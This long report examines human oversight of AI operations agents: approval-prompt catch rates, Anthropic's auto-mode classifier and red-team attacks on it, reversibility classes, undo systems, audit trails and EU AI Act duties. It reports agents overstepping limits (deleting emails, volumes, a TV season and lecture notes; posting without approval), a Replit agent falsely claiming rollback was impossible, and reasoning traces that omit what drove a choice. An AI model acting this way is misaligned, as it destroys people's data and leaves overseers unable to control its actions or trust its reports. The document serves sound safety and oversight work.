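To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run whatever the tester clicked. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

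Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop looks like fatigue, but the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

The testers also had nothing at stake, because the code and the environment weren't theirs. An engineer whose own database is at risk would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it wants customers to let its agent work for longer without interruption. Still, neither point easily explains the gap between 14% and 89%.

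The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. When a good classifier already screens commands, adding a person who approves them out of habit causes delay and provides very little extra protection.

Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a production database. But a model graded the harm, and users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

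Outside companies tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, reported successful attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack using planted text succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence about auto mode, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without permission checks.

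Despite the 13.6% catch rate, Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice makes sense if the engineer knows the system and reads one risky change with full attention, but Anthropic's study didn't test that kind of review.

### Why catch rates differ so much

Other experiments produced both higher and lower rates. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave people ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or reviewing code, and an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a scripted day, in which seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. *When a Permitted Action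 Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had volunteers judge 12 requests each, six of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| Experiment | Participants | Bad actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 303, across nine scenarios | 8.6% of participants noticed the deception |
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 who approved every action | 59.6% |
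| Hossain and colleagues | 80, in four groups with different displays | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and kinds of harm differ. But in the two experiments with high rates, the participants' main job was to judge requests, and every second or third request was bad. In the other two, participants were trying to get something else done, as an engineer on call usually is. Bad commands are also much rarer in production than in any of these experiments.

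Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make people attentive. In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and left ten for the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than those who saw every prompt. But the session lasted only about 11 minutes, so it provides little evidence about fatigue over a working day.

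Yan's third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. Perhaps having written a rule made them feel protected. Some of the approvals were reasonable, since nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight.

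Li and colleagues found that technical experts were often more susceptible than others, because they trusted the agent's working process and paid less attention to its content. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and were easy to verify.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged an agent's finished work. Hossain and colleagues report that the display that helped people find errors faster also gave them more false confidence. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched recordings of an agent using websites and could skip actions they disagreed with. According to Hossain and colleagues, this supervision helped people avoid manipulative pages but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

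### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026 a Meta employee followed wrong advice from an in-house AI agent, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data without authorisation. An engineer had asked the agent to analyse a technical question from the company's forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The Information first reported the incident, citing internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). The company said that no user data was mishandled.

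The word "rogue" fits the agent's unapproved post but not the data exposure, because a person made the change that caused it. A label identified the answer's author as a bot, and Meta says the employee knew this. Public accounts don't include the advice, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the mistake was.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said the incident would have been avoided if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks". That is probably true, but it also means that no other safeguard at Meta caught the error. Anyone who types in an agent's suggestion has in effect approved it, as the Amazon engineer did with the advice from an old wiki. A tool that listed who would gain access might have given the Meta employee a reason to stop, depending on the change.

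Telling an agent to ask first doesn't force it to wait for approval either. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that a month earlier, an agent had deleted the emails of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, although she had told it to confirm with her before acting.

### Bainbridge and Google on lost practice

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described the wider problem, mainly in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people do these tasks badly. Even a motivated person can't watch closely for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires practice, which the automation has removed, and a sense of the system's current state, which operators build up by running it.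 Failures also tend to come in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than usual. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google take nearly the opposite view, writing that trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They think engineers should instead design the limits on agents, check the answers used to test agents, and govern what agents do.

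The decline in catches among Anthropic's testers fits Bainbridge's point about watching, though the people who reached the later prompts may have been hastier. The decline isn't evidence of what happens to an engineer's skill over several years, which aviation research addresses better. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

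If operations work is similar, Google is right about skills such as typing drain commands. Few engineers need to practise this, and doing it by hand causes outages of its own. But Google is wrong about diagnosis and repair, which engineers need to be able to do without their usual tools, as Amazon's engineers had to in the October outage.

Google's design also depends on this knowledge. Engineers approve repairs at L2, handle unfamiliar incidents at L3 and verify the Gold answers. Someone who has never diagnosed a failing cluster would struggle to notice that an agent's diagnosis was wrong.

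Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice in a simulator if that wasn't possible. An operations team could let engineers diagnose some minor incidents before they see the agent's findings, though those incidents would take a little longer to resolve. The team could also measure the loss of diagnostic skill by having engineers diagnose simulated outages without help, once before the agent is deployed and again a year later.

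### Engineers' own errors

Engineers also break production systems, so an agent that makes mistakes may still be an improvement. David Oppenheimer, Archana Ganapathi and David Patterson studied failures at three large internet services in a 2003 paper, "Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?". Operator error was the largest cause of failure at two of them, and these errors were most often configuration mistakes.

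In February 2017, an AWS engineer following an established procedure entered one value incorrectly and removed far more servers than intended. The mistake disrupted S3, Amazon's file storage service, in one region for about four hours. AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave fewer than a minimum number. These limits work equally well whether a person mistypes a command or an agent plans a bad one.

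Cases like these don't give an error rate, because nobody counted the commands that went well. In DBA-Bench, the database test mentioned earlier, human administrators did far better than the best automated method. Newer agents may do better, but this result doesn't support replacing administrators.

Anthropic's study compared people and a model as reviewers, so it can't show which is the better operator. An average error rate also doesn't measure how far a mistake spreads, and an agent's mistakes can spread further than a person's.

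### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps to decide whether a command deserves a person's approval. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed command is harmful, *q* the probability that the reviewer catches it, *L* the loss if it runs, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. On average a review prevents a loss of *p* × *q* × *L*, so it pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

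Suppose one command in 100 is harmful and each review costs $20. Both figures are illustrative, as are all the catch rates below except the one from Anthropic's study.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Review pays when the loss would exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4,000 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | about $14,700 |
| 10% | $20,000 |
| 5% | $40,000 |

If fatigue cuts the catch rate from 50% to 10%, the potential loss at which review pays for itself rises from $4,000 to $20,000. If a classifier has already screened the command, the reviewer can prevent only what the classifier missed. In Anthropic's study, testers caught six such commands in 1,053. At that rate, review would pay for itself only if the potential loss exceeded about $350,000. Losing a production database could easily cost more than that, but restarting a test server would not.

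The formula leaves out several things:

- *Wrong refusals.* A reviewer can also reject a good repair and prolong an outage.
- *Other reviews.* Every extra prompt may lower the catch rate for the rest, so a review that pays on its own can still do harm.
- *Shared mistakes.* The commands that fool an agent may also fool the reviewer, like the Prisma command whose name suggested a harmless comparison. A reviewer's average catch rate is then too optimistic.
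- *Ruin.* A company that couldn't survive a loss should pay more to prevent it than the average suggests.
- *Learning.* Reviewers learn about the system by reading changes, which has some value even when they approve every one.

The harm from delay also varies. During an outage, the requests that fail while the agent waits for approval can matter far more than the engineer's time.

The timing of checks matters as well as their number. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected time for a task, including the time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with checks along the way than with one check at the end, and 39 people preferred the checks along the way. The model assumes that people can repair an error by redoing the work. An irreversible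 deletion has to be checked before it runs, regardless of the model's schedule.

### What to ask, and what to show

A person's approval is most useful when the loss would be large, nobody could quickly reverse the action, and the right decision depends on something that software can't look up. An agent should always ask before deleting a live volume. The same applies to draining a cluster at a regional peak, because the engineer may know about a sale that isn't on the calendar. Asking mostly adds delay when the agent is about to read a log, restart a test server or drain a cluster whose traffic other clusters can easily absorb.

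Software can refuse clear violations itself. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks an action if it breaks the user's restriction, or if the record is too incomplete to tell. With one agent, the monitor reduced the share of malicious runs with forbidden actions from 43% to 5%, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. They suggest sending unclear cases to a person, along with a note of what evidence is missing.

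Their experiment with people also shows how much the display matters. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send report.csv to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
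|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact command details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Stating the consequence brought a further gain, but that could be due to chance. The display that stated the consequence was no slower to use than the log. It didn't help when the violation depended on several linked steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests.

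At PocketOS, an approval prompt with the raw request would have shown volumeDelete and a long identifier, and a tired person might well have approved it. A better prompt would have shown that the request would delete the disk holding the live booking database, that the task was in staging, and that the token came from an unrelated file. Railway or the harness could have supplied each of these facts without relying on what the agent reported.

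For a change to production, the reviewer should see:

- the original request and any limits on it
- the exact command and its target, with a new approval required if either changes
- which environment the target belongs to and who is using it now
- the predicted effect, from a dry run where one exists
- the evidence for the change, including some that the agent didn't select, and any check that failed or never ran
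- whether anyone can undo the action, and for how long

A team can measure whether its reviewers read these prompts by using Anthropic's method of occasionally showing them a dangerous command that will never run. If most reviewers approve it, more prompts won't protect production, and the team should remove the agent's permission or build a delay into the action.

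## Undoing an agent's actions and recording them

In autumn 2026, news sites reported that AI agents had deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series and a law professor's lecture notes. The professor got his files back from Dropbox. The television company's backup had failed, so its staff have to edit the whole season again.

### The Challenge and a set of lecture notes

The series is the Swedish edition of The Challenge, a competition show that Mastiff produces for the broadcaster TV4. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work. The raw footage survived, but Digital Trends reports that the premiere has moved from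 22 November to 2027.

TV4 disputes the agent's role, though its account changed over time. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 at first knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then said that no agent had acted on its own, and later TV4 said its investigation had found a human error at Mastiff and "not AI". A finding of human error doesn't rule out an agent's involvement, because giving an agent too much access is also a human error, as in Amazon's account of the Cost Explorer outage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, so outsiders can't settle the question, although nobody disputes that the backup failed.

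William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he returned from lunch to a message saying that the agent had accidentally deleted his autumn syllabus and a set of class notes and had not restored them. The agent asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox. That was much more useful than Replit's agent falsely stating that a rollback was impossible.

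The harm from each deletion depended on what copies remained. Dropbox still had the professor's files. Mastiff can rebuild the season from raw footage, but that would take months, so in practice the deletion was not reversible.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions by what it would take to undo them.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
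|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost and an acceptable result | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Never act without authorisation |

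An action belongs in R1 only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. R3 also includes any change to access, credentials or the availability of a service.

Applying these definitions to five common actions gives roughly the following results. They are inferences from the definitions, not ratings from the paper.

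| Action | Likely class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a setting | R1 if the agent saved the old value and can restore it | R3 if the setting controls access or availability |
| Restarting a service | R3, because it interrupts availability | R4 if the server's memory held unsaved work |
| Deleting a volume | R4 if no copy exists | R3 if the hosting company can restore it; R1 if nobody was using it and the agent can cancel the deletion |
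| Sending an email to a customer | R4 | A delay before sending, while the agent can still cancel |
| Disclosing a secret to an outsider | R4 | Nothing; a new password prevents later use but doesn't undo earlier use |

The restart shows why a team shouldn't decide on approvals from the class alone. Nobody can undo a ten-second interruption, but it hardly matters on one server out of forty. A changed setting that anyone can restore in a second could still stop all payments for an hour before somebody notices. Waghmare and Sufi therefore consider reversibility alongside severity and permissions.

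The classes are also hard to assign consistently. Sufi, with help from an AI system, reviewed 148 tools, agreed with the draft class for only 75 and chose a higher one for 67. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could see a change and who could reverse it. Who can do each varies between companies, so a team would have to rate the tools on its own systems.

The classes also did not reduce the number of approval requests in the paper's test. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 harmless runs that other researchers had recorded. The rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule that requires approval before every write. Saving a copy before suitable file changes would have removed only one request. Saving copies may remove more requests in operations work, because many of the changes there are to settings that software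 can save and restore.

### Snapshots, delayed deletion and compensating actions

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring it undoes a mistake but also removes everything that happened since. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete the copies, as the PocketOS agent's token seemed to. Waghmare and Sufi's design also treats a change as restorable only after confirming that a copy exists. When the copy failed in their tests, the system withheld the edit. A similar check might reveal a broken backup before a deletion, though only a practice restore shows that the backup works.

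Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour wait, allows quick recovery without rolling back anything else on the system. But somebody has to notice the mistake before the wait ends, and the delay doesn't help if an agent overwrites a file instead of deleting it.

A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund after a mistaken charge. It may leave traces. For example, the customer's statement will show both the charge and the refund. Waghmare and Sufi found that removing a newly created table from a database left an empty internal table behind. If the remaining difference is acceptable and the cost is known, the original action belongs in R2.

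Someone also has to prepare a compensating action for each kind of change. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recovery from faults, does not test compensating actions because its agents had none prepared. It also leaves out snapshots, because an agent can't take a snapshot of another company's payment service.

### How Stratus reverses a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe the design of Stratus, the operations agent that later did well in SREGym. Stratus consists of several agents, and only two of them can change the system. One carries out repairs and the other undoes them. A repair works like this:

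1. Stratus records the state of the system and calculates how severe the problem is.
2. The repair agent runs a plan of at most 20 commands. A lock keeps the undo agent from making changes at the same time.
3. Stratus calculates the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If the severity has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

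The severity of a state *s* is a weighted sum:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

|*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service guarantees and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe.

Stratus runs on Kubernetes, where engineers describe the state they want and the software works towards it. The undo agent can therefore resubmit the old description of whatever the repair agent changed. If an action can't be reversed, Stratus rejects it or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

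Chen and colleagues prove that the severity after each repair attempt can never exceed the starting value. A plan that raises the severity ends in an undo, which returns the system to its earlier state. The proof assumes a perfect undo, which they acknowledge remains difficult in practice, particularly when an application has its own internal state or has contacted outside systems.

They tested the value of undo on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o:

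| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after undoing the failed attempt | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undoing it | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless Stratus first undid the effects of the failed attempt. The test was small and used an old model, but the difference was large. On ITBench, Stratus solved 9 of the 18 problems, but 8 of those 9 by restarting programs, a shortcut that ITBench's scoring allows.

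Undo also depends on noticing that something went wrong. Stratus, for example, would keep a change that cleared the alerts by deleting customers' queued orders. Its rules against destructive commands should block such a change, but Chen and colleagues concede that the rules may not recognise every destructive command.

### Restoring the agent's context along with the files

After a team restores files, the agent's context (the text in the model's input) may still describe the files as they were before the restoration. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores both together. The system saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, the agent chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short summary of what it has learned. The system restores both the files and the context from that checkpoint, then adds the summary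 to the context so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 of their own engineering tasks, each with several requirements, and it raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. They also took 50 runs in which an agent had got stuck and continued each one both with AgentRewind and with an agent that could only keep going. AgentRewind completed 30% of these runs, compared with 8% for the other agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, success rose less, from 78.7% to 83.1%. This may be partly because the researchers' own tasks include more operations that ordinary tools can't undo.

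Restoring the context without the files left the agent working from a description that no longer matched the files. Its success rate was 43.9%, worse than without rewinding at all.

In one task, an agent had to repair a program library and preserve six deliberately broken test files. An agent without rewind repaired the library, then ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. The agent made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. Restarting the task brought back the originals but discarded the finished repairs. AgentRewind went back to the moment before the tool ran, which recovered the files and kept the repairs.

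These results carry over only partly to production, because AgentRewind restores files in a working folder and can't reverse network requests or changes in outside services. Suppose an agent emails a customer, gets stuck and rewinds to a point before the email. The customer still has the email, but the agent's context no longer contains it, so the agent may send it again unless the summary mentions it. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to limit what an agent repeats after a rewind.

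### Stopping halfway

Stopping an agent partway through a change can leave the system worse off than either the original fault or the finished repair. Chen and colleagues give the example of a three-step upgrade in which the agent reduces a service to zero running copies, installs the new version and starts three copies again. The severity score starts at 15, rises to 22 during the work and ends at 11. If an engineer sees the agent doing something odd and stops it after the first step, the service has no running copies and nobody can use it.

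Chen and colleagues call the states in the middle of a plan "hidden" because Stratus's other agents act only on the states before and after it, but customers would notice them. A stop button such as Google's therefore needs to do more than pause the agent. The engineer should be able to see which steps of each unfinished plan have run and choose whether to finish the plan or undo it.

Faults can also interrupt a plan. Sah and colleagues tested this with the models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four simulated tasks that each require several changes, such as replacing a cloud service or restructuring a database. They introduced one fault per run. The table counts only tasks that the agent could complete when nothing went wrong.

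| Agent's response | Recovered from a fault before the change | During the change | After the change, before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Check the current state, then try again | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Retrying is safe before the change, when nothing has happened yet, but during the change it never worked and duplicated effects in 82.5% of runs. Checking first helped in only one of the four tasks, where the agent could confirm that the new service was already running and only had to switch the traffic over. In another task, an interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked further work, and the agent had no suitable way to remove it.

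In the last column, the change succeeded but the reply got lost. The agent receives an error and may repeat the request, for example charging a customer twice. A common remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. When only some servers supported these keys, agents recovered in 33% of runs across all 12 tasks. When every server supported them, agents using the same models recovered in 97%. The keys didn't help with changes that stopped halfway, because each key covers one request and not the whole plan.

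### When later changes depend on an earlier one

Undoing a change gets harder as other people build on it. Suppose an agent doubles the checkout service's limit on database connections, and a developer then releases a new version of the service that needs the higher limit. If an engineer later decides that the agent's change was a mistake and restores the old limit, the checkout will fail.

Waghmare and Sufi tested smaller versions of this problem. An agent edited a file, somebody else edited another paragraph, and the researchers then undid the agent's edit in different ways. Restoring the whole file erased the other person's work every time. Comparing the versions and removing only the agent's edit kept that work. When both edits were on the same line, the comparison method left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

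Undoing an agent's changes to a database could also destroy later work. If somebody added a row to a table that the agent had created, removing the table also deleted the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original state would have passed. Undoing the latest change in Git could remove a colleague's newer work and leave the agent's change in place. These tests were small and excluded simultaneous edits, but they show that a recovery check has to look for lost later work as well as the original mistake.

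*SAFEFLOW* (2025), a design for agent systems, records the dependencies between steps. When a step fails, the system can find the later steps that relied on it and undo or replan them. This should work well for the agent's own steps. In the checkout example, though, a colleague made the dependent change, so the record would help only if it also included her release and its need for the higher limit. Software can detect two edits to the same line, but often only she knows that her release relies on someone else's setting.

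### What an audit trail must contain

An audit trail helps a team choose what to undo and helps investigators work out why the agent acted. In the case of The Challenge, it could probably settle the dispute between Aftonbladet's sources and TV4.

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Who gave the agent access, and to what? | The permission change and the name of the person who made it |
| What was the agent's task? | The original instruction and any later changes to it |
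| Did anyone approve the deletion? | The approval, the approver's name and exactly what the request showed |
| What did the agent have to go on? | The files, tool results and stored notes in the model's input, with the versions of the model and its instructions |
| What deleted the edit? | The exact command, its target, the time and the identity that sent it |
| Did the command finish? | One entry before it ran and another with the result |
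| Could anyone restore the files? | The location of the saved copy and the result of the last practice restore |
| What has changed since? | Later changes to the same files, including those by people |

Each agent must have its own identity, as at Google. SAFEFLOW records an identifier, time, source, destination and status for each action, and links the action to the user's task. The status is either incomplete or complete, so after an interruption an engineer can find the step where the plan stopped. If the server's reply was lost, the engineer still has to check on the server whether the change happened.

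An audit trail doesn't always contain enough information to reverse an action. A log entry may record that an agent changed a setting from 100 to 200, which is enough to restore the old value, but an entry for a deleted video file doesn't contain the video. A full record of the model's input can contain passwords and customers' data, so the team has to restrict who can read it.

### Who writes the record

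The agent shouldn't write its own audit trail, even if nobody suspects it of deception, because it may leave out a step or describe one wrongly. If the reply to a payment request is lost, the agent may not know that the payment succeeded and may send the request again. Its honest summary could then mention one payment when the customer paid twice. Sah and colleagues counted duplicates by monitoring the requests and their effects directly, because the agents' final answers could omit them.

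When AgentRewind rewinds an agent, it removes the abandoned attempt from the agent's context and keeps only the agent's summary of it. An investigator who relied on that context would miss most of what the agent had tried. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, a rewind adds an entry to the log without erasing earlier ones, so the abandoned steps stay on record.

The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. If an agent can delete any file on a server, it can delete a log there too, perhaps while trying to free up disk space. The harness can send each entry to another machine, using a credential the agent doesn't have. But the harness records only the commands that pass through it, and an agent may find another way to run commands. The hosting company's log would include those commands, so investigators should compare the two logs.

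Outsiders rarely get records of what an agent did. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reviews several operations agents in live use and cautions that every report on them comes from the operator that built the agent. Without the logs, nobody else can check how often those operators had to reverse an agent's actions.

### Recorded reasoning and recorded actions

Many models write out their reasoning before they choose a command, and a harness can save that text. It is better evidence than an explanation the model writes afterwards, but it may omit whatever most influenced the choice. Anthropic's 2025 paper "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested models on questions that came with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator can't assume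 that the reasoning is complete.

A server's record of a deletion is better evidence than the model's written reasoning because the server creates the record when it carries out the command. The record can still be wrong if the software has a bug or someone altered the log, but investigators can check it against other systems and the missing data. They have no comparable way to check whether a sentence such as "this volume is probably unused" led to the deletion or whether the model was going to delete the volume anyway.

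The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping because it can suggest what to investigate. If the agent wrote that a volume looked unused, investigators can check the recorded input to see whether information about the volume's users was available, and the recorded commands to see whether the agent looked it up. If the agent never did, the team can make the deletion tool check for users itself, whatever the agent's actual reason was.

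## What law and official guidance require of human oversight

From 2 December 2027, EU law will require human oversight and logging for the listed uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including those in critical infrastructure. Most agents that restart servers probably won't be in that class. Banks and other financial firms already have to control every change to their computer systems, whether a person or software makes it. Security agencies from seven countries have published advice on AI that works with pumps, circuit breakers and other physical equipment.

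### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, which develop AI systems and supply them or put them into use under their own name, and on deployers, which use them. A company that builds an operations agent for its own servers is both. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the overseer be able to:

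- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

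Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. It sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where deployers can't act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it (with exceptions for police and border control). For other systems, the oversight has to suit the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. An agent that restarts servers without approval could therefore comply, as long as an engineer can follow what it is doing and stop it. A regulator might still expect approval before a dangerous action.

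Stopping "in a safe state" requires more than a pause, because an agent that halts halfway through an upgrade can leave the service down.

Two of the requirements are weaker than they look. The overseer must be able to reverse the system's output, but the article doesn't require the provider to make every action reversible, and some actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data, can't be reversed. The overseer must also "remain aware" of automation bias, which brief training might be enough to satisfy. Awareness may not help much, given that most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

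### Competence, authority and logs

Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support those people. A junior engineer who is able to stop the agent but not authorized to do so would not meet that standard, nor would a senior engineer who is authorized but can no longer diagnose a fault without the agent.

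A deployer must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. If this happens during a large outage, the team loses its agent when the team is busiest, so it needs a way to work without one.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Deployers must retain the logs they control for at least six months. These requirements cover the agent's own logs but not those of the service it worked on, which investigators also need.

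The Act sets minimum contents for these logs only in the case of remote biometric identification. Neither article explicitly requires a deployer to store the log where the agent can't change it or to record who approved a command, so a log could comply with both articles and still fall short of an audit trail.

### Which operations agents the Act covers

These duties apply to AI in certain regulated products and to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Those uses include AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

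The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and redefined "safety component" as a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, service efficiency or performance optimisation doesn't qualify, with an exception that depends on the effects of a failure.

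The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which predate the amendment, read the category narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Its user must also be an organisation that an EU country has formally identified as a critical entity, meaning that it provides an essential service. Applied to operations agents, the texts give roughly these results:

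| What the agent does | Listed sector? | Safety component? | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts an online shop's checkout | No | Irrelevant | No |
| Restarts servers at a cloud provider | Yes, if the provider is a critical entity | Probably not, because it protects availability | No |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes |
| Restarts a grid operator's billing server | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |
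| Opens breakers to protect an overloaded power line | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, unless an independent system already prevents the harm | Yes |

The fire alarm is the European Commission's example. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes tools that manage trouble tickets or optimise a network, and an agent that restarts servers is closer to those tools than to a fire alarm. By this reading, the Act would probably not have covered the software behind Amazon's October outage, even if that software had been an AI system operating in Europe.

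That is hard to reconcile with Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, which justifies regulating these systems because their failure could endanger lives and disrupt social and economic activity. A cloud outage can disrupt economic activity and could delay treatment at a hospital. The new definition includes components whose failure endangers people, so a lawyer could argue that it covers an agent able to take down a hospital's servers. The draft guidelines support the opposite reading, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

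The Commission's examples for electricity are also difficult to tell apart. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. One possible difference is how much depends on the output. The Commission also treats a system that warns of coming outages as not high-risk, partly because it doesn't act by itself. That reason wouldn't apply to an agent that operates breakers.

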